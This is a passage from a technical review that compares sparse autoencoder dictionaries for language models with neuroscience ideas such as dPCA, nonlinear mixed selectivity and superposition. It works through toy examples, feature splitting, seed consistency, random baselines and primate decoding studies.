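A single pass is also less accurate. In the three-direction example, latent 1 should equal 1 when feature 1 is active alone, with feature 2, or with feature 3. Those three responses don't lie on a line, and a linear function plus a constant that equals 1 at three such points equals 1 everywhere in the plane, so the entry for latent 1 would also be 1 instead of 0 when only feature 2 is active. No choice of V and b avoids this. TopK and JumpReLU don't fix it either, because neither changes the values of the entries it keeps. Solving the nonnegative L1 problem for each input gives the correct values in all of these cases.

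### The scale of current dictionaries

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on open language models of the Qwen3 family. For the two smaller models, they covered three places within every layer. The smallest model has 1.7 billion parameters and 28 layers, and the larger of its two dictionary sizes is about 65,000 latents. The 84 dictionaries of this size have about 5.5 million latents in total. Shi and colleagues describe a single dictionary with 10 million latents, shared across the 18 layers of one model. It is part of a transcoder, a related method that reproduces the computation of part of a network as well as its representations.

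Larger dictionaries explain more of the variance, but with diminishing returns. Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model as 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. This gives about 27% for 65,000 latents and 22% for a million. The curve levels off near 19%, although that figure is extrapolated beyond the sizes they tested. Part of the remainder may be activity that is not sparse.

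### Features that split as the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary often splits a latent into several. If latents were the network's own features, it should instead keep the ones already found and add missing ones. Dorrell gives an example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary instead had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

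The objective produces splitting even if the network has a general base64 feature, so splitting does not show that the network lacks one. Suppose that the network represents base64 along p and two subtypes along q₁ and q₂, where all three are orthogonal unit vectors and each subtype occurs only within base64. A digit in base64 then produces p + q₁. A dictionary with the true directions p, q₁ and q₂ needs two active latents, with an L1 norm of 2. A dictionary with the merged directions (p + q₁)/√2 and (p + q₂)/√2 needs one active latent with a value of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the response perfectly, so the L1 penalty pushes training toward the merged one.

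The same arithmetic explains feature absorption. If the dictionary has a merged latent for digits but none for letters, a general base64 latent has to fire on the letters and can stay off for the digits. Someone reading its activations would see a base64 detector that oddly doesn't fire on digits.

Dorrell proves a more general version. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is active, so the dictionary cannot have latents for both a general concept and its special cases. As the dictionary becomes very wide, the optimum has a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data, which is close to the trivial model with one feature for every condition. The number of latents in use is therefore a poor estimate of d, the number of features in the network.

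These results describe the ideal optimum, but real autoencoders have a limited encoder and imperfect training. Dorrell checked the conditions on real autoencoders and found that they held on the training data but were increasingly violated on less similar data. So the theory seems to describe how dictionaries behave on the data they were fitted to. This pattern also suggests that a dictionary partly reflects its training text.

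Reconstruction error also distorts the dictionary by rewarding latents for explaining variance, whether or not the network uses that variance. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on the network's output after the first position in the text. An ordinary dictionary devoted 593 latents to this direction, while one trained to preserve the output devoted two.

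### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Training starts from random weights, so a different random seed can lead to a different dictionary. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) cite an overlap as low as 30% between autoencoders with the standard L1 penalty that differed only in the seed. They argue that researchers should routinely measure this overlap and that the instability is avoidable.

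Song and colleagues' measure pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average absolute cosine between paired directions. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from the order, sign and length of their directions. On activations from a language model, TopK autoencoders scored about 0.80, far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. But an average of 0.80 could mean that most latents match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that typical pairs are about 37° apart. Song and colleagues found that consistency depends on how frequent a feature is. The verbal descriptions of paired latents also tended to be more similar when scores were higher.

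They also tested the method on synthetic data with 16 known directions in 8 dimensions and three directions active at a time. The TopK autoencoder scored 0.97 against the true directions, and the standard one scored 0.63. In only 8 dimensions, two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6 against each other by a rough calculation, so the standard autoencoder had learned almost nothing about the directions.

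A uniqueness theorem supports the choice of TopK. If two dictionaries both reconstruct the data exactly with k active latents, and both have unique sparse solutions in the sense described above, they must be the same up to the order and scale of their features. The theorem requires a particular set of k·C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. Even the synthetic test would need 940,800 examples, but it used 50,000, and a real dictionary would need far more. Real autoencoders also don't reconstruct their data exactly. The theorem makes consistency plausible, but the main evidence for it has to be the measured 0.80.

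Consistency between runs also doesn't guarantee correctness. The merged base64 latents minimise the loss, so two runs could learn exactly the same latents and both misdescribe the network.

### Autoencoders that stay close to random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200, where a direction counts as found if some latent has a cosine above 0.8 with it.

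When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them for the most frequent features. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The test is hard, though, because k log(d/k) is about 101 and the space has 100 dimensions, so the bound doesn't guarantee that even someone who knew every direction could recover the values.

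Real activations have no known directions to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that can't learn properly. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. One baseline froze the latents' directions at random values. A second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. A third froze the encoder, so a random projection of the activations and a learned threshold determined when each latent was active.

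They scored all of these on standard tests. Probing measures how well one latent, or five, can predict a concept such as the sentiment of a text, with 0.5 as the chance level. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents for "Paris" makes the model place the city in Japan while it still associates the city with French. The results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds, were:

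| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions held near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

To test interpretability, a language model described each of 200 latents based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate the latent. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the version with directions held near random.

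Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, but the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The version with frozen directions did well on probing and badly on causal editing, and the version held near random did the reverse. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained version was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. It is fairer to say that the baselines come close to trained autoencoders than that they match them, and the gap in probing is substantial with five latents.

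"Near random" also needs qualifying, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to that starting point. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each latent could align with a real feature much more closely than a random direction would. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting point, but this doesn't exclude a partial match. Their stricter version, with a limit of 0.95, still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature orthogonal to the starting point. It scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on causal editing, so the scores fall only slowly as the latents are held closer to their starting points.

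Shi and colleagues add that each baseline still trains the parameters it doesn't freeze. This matters most for interpretability, because the test depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the baselines trained the encoder freely. In the one that didn't, only about 30% of latents had an accuracy above 0.7. A good description of when a latent is active therefore provides some evidence about the encoder but very little about the latent's direction.

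Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and the findings support that criticism well. They don't support the further inference that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. Korznikov and colleagues infer this because TopK's baselines also scored close to the trained version on real activations. But those scores can't show whether an autoencoder has found the right directions, so they can't show that TopK failed to find them. The consistency that Song and colleagues measured for TopK on a language model is evidence against that inference.

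Some tests do distinguish trained directions from random ones. Makelov and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied the circuit that a language model uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They tried to change the model's answer by editing a few latents, and a dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse at this than trained ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment, the same kind of baseline also did worse on causal editing, scoring 0.55 against 0.72 for trained dictionaries.

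## Describing one small experiment both ways

dPCA and sparse autoencoders usually run on very different data, so their results say little about how the two descriptions relate. A small experiment with known responses makes the comparison easier. Suppose that a stimulus s and a decision d each take the value +1 or −1 (d no longer counts the features). The population's average response, measured relative to its mean, is

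h = s·u + d·v + s·d·w.

The vectors u and v are the directions of the two main effects, and w is the direction of their interaction. Any four average responses fit this equation, since it is the same split that dPCA starts from.

### Three axes or four directions

Let u, v and w be orthogonal and have the same length a. The four conditions then produce these responses:

| Condition | Stimulus s | Decision d | Response |
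|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | u + v + w |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | u − v − w |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −u + v − w |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −u − v + w |

Each response has a squared length of 3a², and the inner product of any two is −a². The cosine between them is therefore −1/3, and the four points are the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

The first description of these points uses three orthogonal axes, with the values s, d and s·d. Each value is +1 or −1 on every trial, so none of them is sparse. The second uses four directions, one for each condition, and only one is active on any trial. Four directions in three dimensions form an overcomplete dictionary, and these overlap as little as possible. Projecting a response onto the four directions, scaled so that the active one gives 1, gives −1/3 for each of the others. A ReLU sets those to zero, which recovers all four values exactly. The second description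 counts as superposition, but both reproduce the points without error.

It is a mild case, though. The four values always add up to 1, so they vary along only three dimensions, and a linear function plus a constant recovers them as well as the ReLU does. The overlap also depends on subtracting the mean response. If the mean response is orthogonal to u, v and w and has length a, adding it back raises the inner product of each pair of directions from −a² to zero, so the same population has four orthogonal directions in four dimensions.

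If w = 0, the points form a rectangle in a plane, and two axes are enough. The four condition directions still work, but they now lie in two dimensions. A third description also fits, in which the features "stimulus A", "stimulus B", "left" and "right" lie along u, −u, v and −v, and two of them are active on each trial. Counting the features in a description that fits therefore can't show which picture is right.

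### Observations that favour one description

Leaving out a condition is more informative. If w = 0, the responses to the first three conditions determine the fourth:

h₄ = h₂ + h₃ − h₁.

The first of the two example neurons used earlier to explain dPCA has rates of 10, 6 and 4 in these three conditions. The formula predicts 6 + 4 − 10 = 0, which is correct. The second has rates of 12, 4 and 2, so the formula predicts −6, but the actual rate is 2.

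In general, the additive formula's prediction is off by 4w. The description with one direction per condition gives no prediction, so the best simple guess is the average of the three measured responses. If u, v and w are orthogonal, that guess is off by 4/3 of the length of the true response. The additive formula does better only if the interaction accounts for less than a ninth of the variance across conditions. In the tetrahedron it accounts for a third, so the average is the better guess.

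Another test is to change the stimulus from −1 to +1 with the decision held fixed, which shifts the response by 2u + 2dw. If w = 0, the shift is the same for both decisions, so the stimulus has one direction. In the tetrahedron, the shift is 2(u + w) for one decision and 2(u − w) for the other, and these are orthogonal. Their average is 2u. Adding this to the response in condition 3 gives u + v − w, which never occurs in the experiment. It is opposite to the response in condition 4 and equally close to the other three.

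Description length, the information needed to write a description down, matters more as the number of variables grows. With n binary variables there are 2ⁿ conditions. If the effects add, the mean and n directions describe all of them. For ten variables, that means 11 vectors, compared with 1,024 if each condition has its own. Specifying a single trial takes ten bits either way (ten signs, or one item out of 1,024), so the saving comes entirely from the smaller dictionary. There is no saving if every interaction is present, because the analyst then needs the mean and 1,023 axes. If only eight of the 1,024 combinations occur, listing those eight responses is shorter than listing 11 vectors.

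The L1 penalty of a sparse autoencoder measures the total activation of the latents, and it can be lower for the wrong description. Take ten additive variables whose directions are orthogonal and have length 1. A dictionary with two latents for each variable, one per sign, has 20 latents, and ten of them are active with a total value of 10. A dictionary with one latent per condition has a single active latent with a value of √10, or about 3.2. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, even though the effects are perfectly additive. It merges base64 with its subtypes for the same reason. Only a limit on the number of latents pushes training towards the smaller dictionary, so one latent per condition is not evidence of an interaction. A readable dictionary does not imply superposition either, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary learning can recover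 interpretable features without it.

### What nonlinear mixing adds

Neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity produce the interaction vector w, which mainly helps by letting a linear readout compute more functions of the variables. Four conditions can be split into two pairs in three ways: by stimulus, by decision, and by whether s and d are equal. The third split is the exclusive-or problem. No straight line can separate its pairs when the four responses form a rectangle, because each pair occupies opposite corners. When the responses form a tetrahedron, projecting them onto w separates the pairs.

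Rigotti and colleagues looked for this benefit in the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys saw two different objects in sequence, drawn from a set of four, and had to remember which they had seen and in what order for a recognition or recall test. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test give 24 conditions, and the data came from 237 neurons. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimension of the activity from the number of two-class divisions of the conditions that a linear classifier can reproduce. The maximum is 24, counting the mean as one dimension. If the effects of the first object, the second object and the test only added, the dimension could be at most 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8.

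The recorded population reached the maximum dimension after Rigotti and colleagues enlarged it by resampling. They made artificial neurons by relabelling the objects, so that a neuron tuned to one object also yielded a neuron with the same responses to another. This assumes that the brain treats the objects interchangeably, so the maximum is an extrapolation to a larger population. Relabelling can't create an interaction, because an additive neuron stays additive, but noise in the measured averages can look like one. The useful control is therefore a simulated population with matched noise, in which each neuron follows a single variable. Shi and colleagues report that the dimension of this population stayed below the maximum. The dimension of the real activity also dropped on trials in which the monkeys made errors. This links dimension to behaviour but doesn't show that it caused the correct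 responses.

Other recordings suggest the interactions are modest. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. The dimension can still be high, because a linear classifier can use a direction with little variance as long as the noise along it is small.

### Decoders that transfer to new conditions

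A small interaction can give a population most of the benefits of both geometries. If u and v have length 1 and w has length ½, all three splits are linearly separable. A decoder trained to read the stimulus using only the trials with d = +1 learns the direction u + w. Along this direction, the two training conditions differ by an amount proportional to |u|² + |w|² = 1.25. For the trials with d = −1, the corresponding difference is |u|² − |w|² = 0.75, so the signal is 60% as strong and has the correct sign. In the regular tetrahedron, the signal for these trials is zero, and the decoder performs at chance.

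In this example, the interaction accounts for exactly one ninth of the variance, so the additive formula predicts the missing response no better than the average of the other three does. The decoder still transfers, which means successful transfer is a weaker result than predicting the response.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) tested both properties in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a reward for two of the images but not for the other two. After 50–70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once without any signal, so the current set of rules, or context, was a hidden variable. After seeing a changed rule for one image, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in the new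 context, so they had inferred the switch.

Four images in two contexts give eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, value (whether the trial was rewarded) and action. For each split, Bernardi and colleagues trained linear decoders on some of the conditions and tested them on the others. They called a variable "abstract" if its decoders transferred better than they would for randomly placed points. They also measured how accurately a linear decoder trained on examples from all eight conditions separated the two groups in each split. Shattering dimensionality is the average of this accuracy over all 35 splits, with chance at 0.5.

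| Area | Neurons | Shattering dimensionality before the image | Variables that transferred before the image | Shattering dimensionality after the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 629 | 0.70 | Context, value | 0.88 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 414 | 0.75 | Context, value, action | 0.89 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 335 | 0.74 | Context, value, action | 0.88 |

Before the image appeared, these variables referred to the previous trial. Ordinary decoders worked for nearly every split, but very few transferred. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with an accuracy of about 0.9, but transfer was at chance. So a variable can be decoded accurately without having its own direction, as the tetrahedron also illustrates.

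The responses were not purely additive either. Bernardi and colleagues simulated additive populations with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, and adjusted the lengths of its sides to match the measured transfer for context, value and action. In 100 simulations per area, the shattering dimensionality never reached the measured value. The distorted rectangle is a better model of these areas than either the exact rectangle or the tetrahedron.

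Transfer for context was also lower on error trials, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, which in the two cortical areas is almost as much as transfer fell. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures, noting that the drop in ordinary decoding was not significant, but its estimates were about three times noisier. The data link transfer to behaviour but don't show that ordinary decoding is unrelated to behaviour.

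The held-out conditions were new only to the decoder, since the monkeys had seen them all many times. The test in *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* was closer to real novelty in one respect, because the decoder for "same" or "different" generalised to new pairs of numbers. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied people chasing virtual prey with a joystick and found hippocampal neurons with mixed responses to gaze and to the positions of self, prey and predator. According to *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, the population geometry supports transfer there too.

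Artificial networks can acquire the same geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was above 4. In its last hidden layer, only those two of the 35 splits transferred, although ordinary decoders could read all 35 (shattering dimensionality 0.96). Training gave the two reported variables consistent directions, even though the structure of the inputs did not favour them.

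### When mixing makes variables harder to recover

Orhan and Ma (2015) asked how precisely one can recover two separate stimuli from neurons that mix them. In their model, which Shi and colleagues review, each neuron responds to a weighted average of the two stimuli, with nonnegative weights. A simplified linear version shows how mixing reduces precision. Let neuron A respond to stimuli x and y with 0.75x + 0.25y and neuron B with 0.25x + 0.75y, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Then 1.5A − 0.5B gives x with noise of √(1.5² + 0.5²)σ, or about 1.6σ, compared with σ if each neuron responded to only one stimulus. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the noise rises to about 3.6σ.

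The loss occurs because nonnegative weights push the directions of the two stimuli together, making them overlap. Rotating two orthogonal directions by 45° mixes the neurons just as thoroughly without adding noise to the readout, but it requires a negative weight. In Orhan and Ma's numerical comparisons, mixing reduced accuracy more than either halving the neurons' gain or doubling their Fano factor (the variance of the spike count divided by its mean). These results apply to unbiased estimators and to the best linear ones. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that require a function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves, but they don't derive this benefit.

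Johnston (2020) reports an apparently opposite result, that populations with nonlinear mixed selectivity make many fewer decoding errors than unmixed ones with the same number of spikes. The small experiment shows how both results can be right. The responses can form a square or a regular tetrahedron, and giving them all length L roughly stands in for an equal number of spikes. The nearest corners are 1.41L apart in the square and 1.63L apart in the tetrahedron, so the exact condition is easier to identify in the tetrahedron. But along the stimulus axis u, the two stimuli are 1.41L apart in the square and only 1.15L apart in the tetrahedron, because part of the response goes into w.

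If the noise in every direction has a standard deviation of L/4, a linear readout gets the stimulus wrong on 0.23% of trials for the square and 1.0% for the tetrahedron. A nonlinear readout that reports the stimulus of the nearest of the four corners is wrong on at most 0.11% of trials for the tetrahedron. Whether mixing helps or hurts therefore depends on what one wants to recover and which readouts one allows. The same two choices determine how well features can be recovered from superposition.

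### Composing features and superposing them

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call a representation "distributed" if it spreads over many units, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classifies superposition as one type of distributed representation. Olah contrasts the composition of features with their superposition, using four codes for coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. Each neuron in these codes is either on or off.

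Four colours and four shapes make 16 objects. A local code has one neuron for each object. A compositional code has eight neurons, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a green square by turning on two of them. A dense code gives each object its own arbitrary pattern over four binary neurons, which have 16 possible patterns. The local code supports the most flexible linear readout, which could respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles. In the dense code, a linear readout can't select most colours or shapes.

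The dense code doesn't simply carry the compositional code's features on fewer neurons. Its features are whole objects and not colours and shapes, and only one occurs at a time. Olah argues that this is what makes so much superposition possible. With m binary neurons there are 2ᵐ patterns, and n features that combine freely have 2ⁿ combinations, so at most m such features fit. If features never combine, up to 2ᵐ fit, although reading them out then requires a nonlinear function. Sparse features fall in between. For 20 neurons, which have about a million patterns, counting gives these limits:

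| Features active at once | Largest number of features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,448 |
| 3 | 185 |
| Any number | 20 |

These numbers are only upper limits, because having enough patterns doesn't guarantee a readout that is simple or tolerates noise. They do show how quickly composition reduces the room for superposition. A code can still combine the two, as in Thorpe's remaining code, where the colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. The same structure appears in the description of the rectangle that puts "stimulus A" and "stimulus B" along u and −u, and "left" and "right" along v and −v.

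In Olah's terms, the rectangle composes two features, while the tetrahedron is at least compatible with four features that don't compose. If responses add, presenting two conditions at once would help to distinguish these cases. On the rectangle, the responses to conditions 1 and 4 sum to zero, and so do the responses to conditions 2 and 3, so the population would confuse the two pairs. Similarly, a compositional code can't distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a red square and a blue circle. On the tetrahedron, the sums are 2w and −2w, so the population would respond differently to the two pairs.

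Olah also warns that a linear probe can read "red" from the local code even though that code has no feature for red. A successful readout of the stimulus from the tetrahedron is therefore equally compatible with a code that has one feature per condition. Bernardi and colleagues' test guards against inferring a stimulus feature from such a readout, because it requires the readout to transfer.

### Are mixed selectivity and superposition the same thing?

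Superposition always produces some mixed neurons, but mixed neurons don't imply superposition, even when their mixed selectivity is nonlinear. The tetrahedron has three orthogonal axes, for s, d and s·d. If these are the features, there are as many features as dimensions and no interference, yet the neurons can all have nonlinear mixed selectivity. Superposition doesn't require nonlinear mixed selectivity either. A single neuron with the response f₁ − f₂ mixes its two features additively, and it can represent both if they are sparse.

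Nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over more dimensions than there are variables, as when two binary variables fill three dimensions. This makes more classifications available to a linear readout. Superposition instead represents more features than there are dimensions, which makes linear recovery of those features worse.

Shi and colleagues add that the models behind the two ideas differ in more than the sparsity of their features. Orhan and Ma mix tuning curves, which describe how each neuron's response varies with the stimulus, and they forbid negative weights. The toy models of superposition mix directions in activation space with weights of either sign, and they use a ReLU with a negative bias to suppress interference. Neither class of estimator that Orhan and Ma studied includes such a readout, so their result does not limit what superposition can achieve.

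A looser definition would bring the terms closer in meaning. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) defines two features as being in superposition whenever their directions are not orthogonal. The overlapping colour and choice directions in one of Mante and colleagues' monkeys would then qualify, even though hundreds of dimensions were available. This definition still excludes rotated orthogonal features.

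We still don't know how much superposition contributes to polysemantic neurons in trained networks. Shi and colleagues list rotation of the axes and redundancy left by noise in training as competing explanations, and note that no one has measured their relative contributions. Inspecting individual neurons won't settle the question, because Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most strongly activate a trained neuron.

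## When trained networks use few shared axes and when they use many overlapping directions

Unlike a trained language model, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues has known features, because the features are its inputs. Researchers can train it on different kinds of data and see which features it keeps and how much their directions overlap.

### A small autoencoder with known features

The input is the synthetic data described earlier, a list f of d feature values that are each either zero or a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than d, and then tries to rebuild it:

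h = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The readout reuses the feature directions, so the estimate of feature i before the ReLU is |wᵢ|²fᵢ, plus interference from every overlapping feature, plus a bias. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by an importance that the researcher sets. If wᵢ shrinks to zero, the network drops feature i and outputs a constant for it. Training therefore balances the error from dropping a feature against the interference from keeping it.

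In one experiment, a network has five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When every feature is active on every input, the network represents the five most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the other 15. As the features become sparser, it represents more of them, and their directions start to overlap. The less important features share dimensions first, usually in pairs that point in opposite directions. At higher sparsity, other arrangements appear, and even the most important features overlap with others. The pattern is much the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

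The dense result depends on the features having unequal importance. If they are equally important, independent and always active, many choices of directions give the same error, and Elhage and colleagues note that the learned directions are then arbitrary. When features are sparse, some choices give lower error than others. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the network represents about two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, because pairing features in opposite directions works so well.

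### What the ReLU contributes

The earlier example of two on/off features stored in one dimension, as h = f₁ − f₂, also shows when sharing a dimension helps. A network that stores only the first feature and uses the average as its estimate of the second has a total squared error of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a feature is on. Sharing with a linear readout gives the same total error, because it explains half of each feature's variance rather than all of one feature's.

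With a ReLU readout, which recovers rare features almost perfectly, the total error is 2p². For p = 0.05, this is 0.005, compared with 0.0475 for the other two options.

In this comparison, opposed directions beat a dedicated one when p is below ⅓. Shi and colleagues give a threshold of ½ because their dedicated code outputs zero for the missing feature, which is worse than outputting the average. Tuning the scale and bias of the ReLU readout also brings the threshold back to ½.

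The same mechanism works in larger networks. When a feature is inactive, the ReLU sets any negative interference to zero, which is the correct output. A negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the estimates of active features.

Dense features, however, don't always get separate axes. In a comment published with the toy models, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without a bias. When both features are important and usually active, the best solution can point them in the same direction, so that the network stores their sum and reconstructs each feature as half of it. For features that are always active, this gives a total error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one feature. A bias removes this advantage because the network can then output the dropped feature's average, which also gives an error of 1/12.

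### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on correlated features. They used six features in three pairs, where the two members of a pair are always active together but have unrelated values. When the pairs are rarely active, the six directions form a hexagon with partners next to each other. As the pairs become active more often, partners gradually merge into a single direction that represents their sum, and the difference between them is lost. In the dense limit, the solution is equivalent to PCA.

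Prieto and colleagues argue that interference between correlated features can be useful. The simplest example is two features that always have the same value f. If both have weight 1/√2 in a single dimension, the response is h = √2·f, and multiplying it by 1/√2 gives f. Half of each estimate comes from the feature itself and half is interference from its partner, so removing the interference would make the estimate worse. They call this linear superposition because the directions overlap but a linear decoder still recovers the values.

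Linear superposition also needs smaller weights. In the example, the squared weights add up to 1, whereas they would add up to 2 if each of the two features had a direction of length 1. More generally, if d features vary along only m dimensions, the matrix WᵀW can be the projection onto those dimensions, and the squared weights then add up to m. A network that keeps features apart with a ReLU needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so its squared weights add up to about d. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, therefore favours linear superposition where the correlations allow it.

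When the correlations are that strong, the two models are compatible. If d features vary along only m dimensions, they amount to m variables, and one can describe the same responses with either m axes or d overlapping directions. Real data meet this condition only approximately, so the ReLU is still of some use.

Prieto and colleagues tested this with 12 artificial features arranged in a circle like the months, where neighbours tend to be active together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU found the same circular arrangement as PCA. With six to ten dimensions it formed opposed pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction. The switch at six makes sense because 12 features need at least six dimensions to fit as opposed pairs. Tighter compression made the network more like PCA, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't by itself produce the kind of superposition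 that requires a nonlinear readout.

They then used real text, with each input recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a chunk of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovers the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 can be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder. A word counts as recovered if its score reaches 0.5, which is a lax threshold because a perfect score is 1.

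The 522 words don't show that correlations helped, because there are fewer words than dimensions, so each word could have a nearly separate direction. Even without correlations, a linear decoder could explain half the variance of up to 1,600 features from 800 dimensions.

The words about the Beatles are better evidence. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members have scores above 0.5 in real text, but the network barely reconstructs any of them when it is the only word in the input. In 81% of the chunks that contain "Beatles", the surrounding words improve its reconstruction. The bias and the ReLU limit false positives when those words appear without "Beatles", so both mechanisms work on the same feature. Whether such a network represents "Beatles" or infers it from the surrounding words is debatable.

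A meaningful arrangement of directions is even weaker evidence. In a network with 200 dimensions, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology form separate groups, although the network reconstructs many of these words poorly. The groups become less distinct at 800 dimensions and reappear with weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights.

### Weight decay can also remove features

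Weight decay seems to have the opposite effect in another study. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained almost the same autoencoder, with 10 to 100 dimensions, on 1,000 features, some much more frequent than others. With strong weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones. With weak decay, or with a term that pulled every direction towards length 1, it represented nearly all 1,000 features in overlapping directions. This held for a range of feature frequencies.

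The two findings are compatible. Weight decay penalizes giving every feature a full-length direction. If the features are correlated, the network can reduce this penalty by letting them share directions. Liu and colleagues' features are active independently, so sharing doesn't reduce the penalty and the network drops the rare ones. Their result also means one can't predict the regime from the data alone, because the same data produced both regimes.

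Liu and colleagues argue that language models have strong superposition because they must represent more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions. The errors of four families of open models also shrink with width roughly as the paper's toy model predicts. But this argument treats tokens as features, so it provides little evidence about how many abstract features a middle layer contains.

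### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Another reason some networks use few axes is that their computation requires a number. Prieto and colleagues call a feature "presence-coding" if a linear classifier can detect whether a property is present, such as whether a token is the word "cat", and "value-coding" if a linear function can recover the value of a quantity, such as a city's longitude. Value-coding features can form a recognisable shape even when the inputs are uncorrelated, because plotting each city's longitude and latitude gives a map.

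Two trained networks illustrate this. The first receives two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and outputs their relative position as one of eight compass directions. Subtracting the cities' coordinates solves the task. A linear readout fitted to the learned vectors of some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The second network adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113. It represents each number by sines and cosines, which place the numbers around a circle.

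They then removed parts of the learned vectors. In the "kept" column below, only the value-coding directions vary, and all other directions, which make up more than 90% of the dimensions, are fixed. In the last column, the value-coding directions are missing.

| Task | Accuracy of the intact network | Value-coding directions kept | Value-coding directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position of cities | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
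| Addition with remainder | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

The networks clearly use these directions. This was not guaranteed, since in the network fitted to the mouse recordings, the directions that best separated the choices were not the most influential. Accuracy falls by five or six points without the other directions, so they contribute too.

Many task variables, such as motion strength and vibration frequency, look like value-coding features because they are graded and have a value on every trial. To show that a population value-codes frequency, one could fit a linear readout to some frequencies and test it on the others, as with the held-out cities. dPCA doesn't test this, because it would find a frequency subspace even if each frequency produced its own arbitrary pattern of activity.

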